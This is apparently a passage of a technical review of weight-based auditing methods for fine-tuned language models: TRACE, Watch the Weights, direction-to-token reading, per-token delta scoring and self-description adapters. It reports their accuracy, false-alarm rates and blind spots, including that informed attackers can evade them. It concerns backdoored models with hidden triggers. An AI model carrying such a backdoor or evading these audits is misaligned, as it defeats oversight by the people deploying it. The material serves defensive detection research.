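TRACE, the method of Bao and colleagues, scores a delta by how closely its direction matches those of reference fine-tunes. The references are of three kinds, which comply with harmful requests, refuse them, or do useful harmless work. TRACE averages the deltas of the harmful references into one vector, μ_C. It averages the refusing and the useful references separately, then takes the midpoint of those two averages as the harmless vector, μ_N. It then finds the combination closest to the suspect's delta:

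ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N, with γ_C and γ_N at least 0

The score is γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N). For example, γ_C = 0.3 and γ_N = 0.9 give a score of 0.25. The score rises with the share of harmful training examples, but a score of 0.25 does not mean that a quarter of them were harmful.

Bao and colleagues did 760 fine-tuning runs on four base models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using mixtures that ranged from 0% to 100% harmful. Within each base model, the rank correlation between the score and the harmful share was between 0.986 and 0.992. They then trained pairs of models with the same prompts, order and seed. One model in each pair learned to comply with the harmful prompts, and the other learned to refuse. The table compares TRACE with simpler measures by AUROC, averaged over the four base models.

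| Measure | Same data as references | Matched pairs | Another harmful dataset | Entirely new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the delta | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| LoRA spectral statistics | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Top singular vectors | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| TRACE | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TRACE also did well when only 5% of the training examples were harmful, with an AUROC of 0.995 against benign models. Its score correlated with how often attacks got harmful answers, at 0.72 to 0.93 depending on the base model. But the range of scores differs between base models, so an auditor would need to set a threshold for each one. AUROC also doesn't show how many false alarms a given threshold would cause.

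Most of these fine-tunes were small, using 100 examples and LoRA adapters on the query and value projections. The ordering also held in a test with 10,000 mixed examples on Llama and Qwen. Bao and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning or models that had gone through several stages of post-training.

TRACE did badly on backdoored models. Its AUROC was 0.232, which means it usually scored clean models as more harmful than backdoored ones. Adding backdoored references raised the average AUROC to 0.721, but it was 0.99 for Qwen and only 0.56–0.72 for the other three. TRACE can therefore detect the kinds of change in its references, but it isn't a general test for tampering.

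### Why direction can show what shape can't

The direction of a delta probably carries information that its spectrum lacks. This would explain why TRACE succeeds even though Altaf found that the spectrum hardly reveals what a model learned. In the matched pairs, where only the answers to harmful prompts differed, TRACE could almost always distinguish the two kinds of model, while spectral statistics barely could. Altaf's results also support this explanation, since runs on the same kind of data shared more of their top directions than runs on different data.

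However, Altaf's DPO run shared as many top directions with its swapped-preference control as with a repeat run, even though the control had learned no preference.

This could be because Altaf's overlap ignores sign, while TRACE's inner products depend on it. A delta ΔW and its opposite −ΔW have the same singular values and span the same directions, so their overlap is 1, but their cosine is −1. Training a model to comply and training it to refuse may move the weights along similar directions but with opposite signs, a difference that would show up in TRACE's inner products but not in Altaf's overlap. Computing signed cosines between Altaf's DPO runs would test this explanation.

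The poor result for top singular vectors in the table is consistent with the same explanation, but it isn't decisive. Bao and colleagues adapted that measure, which Zhong and Raghunathan designed for output and down projections, to query and value projections.

TRACE also works across training methods whose deltas hardly align. For three of the four base models, the direction from harmless to harmful references in LoRA had a cosine of only 0.003–0.006 with the corresponding direction in full fine-tuning. LoRA references could still be used to rank full fine-tunes by their harmful share, with correlations of 0.92–0.99. A cosine of 0.006 is well above chance, since Llama's query and value matrices have about 670 million entries and two random deltas of that size would typically have a cosine of about 0.00004. This small overlap may be enough to preserve the ranking.

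### Watching for activations along the top directions

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, Watch the Weights, looks for triggers while the model is running. In each layer, it takes the 20 strongest output directions from the output projection and another 20 from the down projection, which gives 1,280 directions for a 32-layer model. It records the range of cosines between activations and each direction on ordinary prompts, then flags any prompt that produces a cosine outside that range.

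The false alarm rate falls as the number of ordinary prompts grows. The n-th prompt has a 1/n chance of setting a new highest value along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new lowest one. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound guarantees a rate below 1% only after about 256,000 prompts.

The table gives the share of triggered prompts that the method flagged by the end of the model's answer. MMLU is the general-knowledge test.

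| How the backdoor was trained | Triggered prompts flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats | False alarms on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, five types | 67–100% | 0.20–0.42% | 0.20–0.39% |
| Full fine-tuning, three types | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% | 0.07–0.12% |
| RLHF with PPO, one type | 99.8% | 0.70% | 0.26% |

The lowest result, 67%, came from a model whose trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan think the method missed these words because they are common in ordinary chats, and it did much better with other trigger words. The method also detects a trigger only when someone uses it, so it can catch triggers in live traffic but can't show before release that a model has none.

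Ordinary models also have directions with clear themes, so finding one is normal. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through instruct versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama and had another model describe what each direction responded to. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one or two in the other models, and all three had directions for writing Midjourney image prompts. Topics in the training data don't always have a matching direction, since political content made up 2–4% of OLMo's sampled training data but no direction had that theme.

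### Turning directions into words

Reading a direction directly doesn't require a triggered prompt. Petrowitsch and colleagues take the four strongest output directions from the same two matrices in each layer and list the tokens each direction makes more likely. The simplest way to find these tokens is to apply the model's output head to the direction, which assumes that later layers leave it unchanged. A better way is to first multiply the direction by a matrix that estimates how later layers will change it.

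The test used 12 backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, one of which brought up whales whenever a secret string appeared. For that model, the simple reading ranked the first whale-related word 28th in its combined list, and the better reading ranked one first. For 11 of the 12 models, the better reading put a word for the hidden behaviour in the top ten.

Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for, so this can compare methods but does not give a false alarm rate. They also trained controls on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. In most controls, the hidden behaviour's words did not rank highly. The exceptions were the two controls for a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, one trained with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning. With LoRA, refusal words ranked as highly in the control as in the backdoored model, and with full fine-tuning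 they ranked only slightly lower. In both cases, the method had mainly detected a change in refusal rather than the backdoor.

They also searched for the trigger by ranking tokens according to how closely they aligned with what the reading matrices had learned to respond to. In four of six models, a trigger token ranked first or second. These triggers also ranked highly in the controls, because they had appeared as often in the controls' training data. An auditor therefore still has to test whether a candidate trigger switches on any behaviour.

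Backdoor examples made up 20–50% of these models' training data. In a large fine-tune with only a few such examples, the strongest directions might reflect only the legitimate training.

### Scoring every token against clean fine-tunes

Khilar's method gives each token k a score for how strongly the delta acts on it:

s(k) = average of ‖ΔW x_k‖ over the matrices that read from the residual stream

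Here x_k is the token's typical input vector at that layer, measured in the trusted base model. In the 2×2 example, a token whose vector points along (1, 1) would score 0.067, and one whose vector points along (1, −1) would score 0.022.

The raw scores are nearly useless, because every fine-tune of a base model tends to amplify the same directions. The token scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore subtracts the mean of each token's scores in clean fine-tunes and divides by their standard deviation. In a test on three backdoored models, the adjusted scores found the trigger in all three, while the raw scores found it in none.

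Khilar fixed the method before building the test models, which learned to agree with a user's wrong answer when a secret phrase appeared. The method ranked part of the phrase first in the whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. These are small models trained on one artificial task, and the phrase appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. The test of the rule for false alarms across learning rates used only six clean models. The corrected result was zero false alarms, but with so few models the true rate could be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level.

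A high token score also doesn't locate the weights that produce the behaviour. Restoring every scanned matrix to its base value left the backdoor working 97% of the time, and in one model the trigger still ranked first after the backdoor had stopped working. Khilar found that someone who knows these methods can evade them, as did Petrowitsch and colleagues, so a normal result doesn't prove that a model is clean.

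An auditor could also have the model describe its own change. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter on 4,660 deltas with known hidden topics. They then added it to 100 new fine-tuned models and had each one name its hidden topic. The answers scored an average of 4.8 out of 5, compared with 1.4 for guesses based on 20 ordinary questions. An adapter trained to report hidden topics was essentially useless for summarizing news that a model had learned, and vice versa. This method is therefore most useful when the auditor already suspects a particular kind of change.

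### Outliers without tampering

When tampering is rare, even a good test can flag mostly clean models. Suppose 10 of 10,000 derivatives have been tampered with, and a test catches all 10 but also flags 1% of the clean ones. About 100 of the 110 or so flagged models would be clean. An outlier is therefore a reason to look further, and the publisher should have a chance to explain it.

The content of an unusual change may not settle the question either. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that a model legitimately fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably give the same words as their whale backdoor. A list of words can't distinguish the two, because they differ in whether the publisher disclosed the behaviour and whether a hidden condition controls it.

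A real hidden weakness can also arise by accident. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, which models develop by learning false shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass. Attackers may be able to exploit them just as they would a planted backdoor. An auditor who confirms that a trigger works has found a security problem, but needs evidence from outside the weights, such as training records, to show that somebody planted it.
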